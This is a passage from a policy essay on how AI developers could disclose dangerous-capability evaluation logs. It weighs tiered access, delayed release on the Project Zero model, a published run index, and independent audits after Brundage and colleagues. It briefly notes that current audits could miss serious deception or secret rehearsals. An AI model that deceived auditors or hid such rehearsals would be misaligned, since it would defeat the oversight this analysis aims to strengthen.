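| Auditors who publish conclusions | They must trust the auditor | They learn little beyond the conclusions |

With tiered access, the public might see only totals, approved researchers might see the log without its most dangerous passages, and a regulator might see everything. This would also reduce the constitutional problem. Under the Monsanto opinion, which WIPO reproduces, the owner of a trade secret loses it by making it public or by telling people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Larkfield could therefore show its log to researchers who had agreed to keep it confidential and still own the secret.

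Someone would have to decide which researchers get access, and if developers chose, they could exclude their critics. Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. If 50 people have access and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking the log in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40%. Researchers might also be unable to quote their evidence, which would keep other experts from checking their conclusions.

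Delayed release is already common in computer security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since July 2025 it has also announced which company and product are affected within about a week of reporting a flaw. An AI developer could similarly publish its test scores when it releases a model and the transcripts later. The law would need to set a deadline for publishing the transcripts, or a developer could keep them secret indefinitely by never fixing the weakness.

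Delaying publication suits software flaws and commercial secrets, which tend to matter less with time, but it does little to reduce the danger of biological methods. But if rivals had to wait a year to read about a flaw that their own models shared, they might release several more models with the same flaw in the meantime.

A developer could also publish an index of its log. Larkfield's would have one line for each of the 420 runs, with the date, task number, model version, time limit, result and reason for any early stop. Readers could find out about the two dropped tasks, the shorter time limit and the abandoned round without learning how to break into anything. They could not tell whether the two tasks really were faulty, or whether the other 38 were hard enough to be a useful test. Rivals would have to design their own tasks, but Larkfield would keep more of its incentive to invent good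 ones.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose independent auditors who would read private records, interview staff and examine the models, then publish their conclusions. A company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises. The public might get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator would get the full version.

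The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to take the company's word. Auditors of AI companies now reach the first level at best. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second soon, but they do not consider the third or fourth feasible yet. An auditor could rule out serious deception at the fourth level, but for now an audit could still miss secret rehearsals.

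Companies that choose and pay their own auditors have a reason to prefer lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend looking for other ways to pay auditors, creating a body to supervise them, like the one that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when a company changes its model in a way that undermines them, which could happen within days or weeks. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, so they may benefit from wider demand for audits.

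Confidential audits could also leave rivals unaware of a danger they share. An auditor who read several developers' logs might find the same flaw in each, but a duty of confidentiality to one client could prevent the auditor from warning another. A law could require auditors to report such flaws to the regulator, which could then warn every developer without naming the company in whose log the flaw was found.
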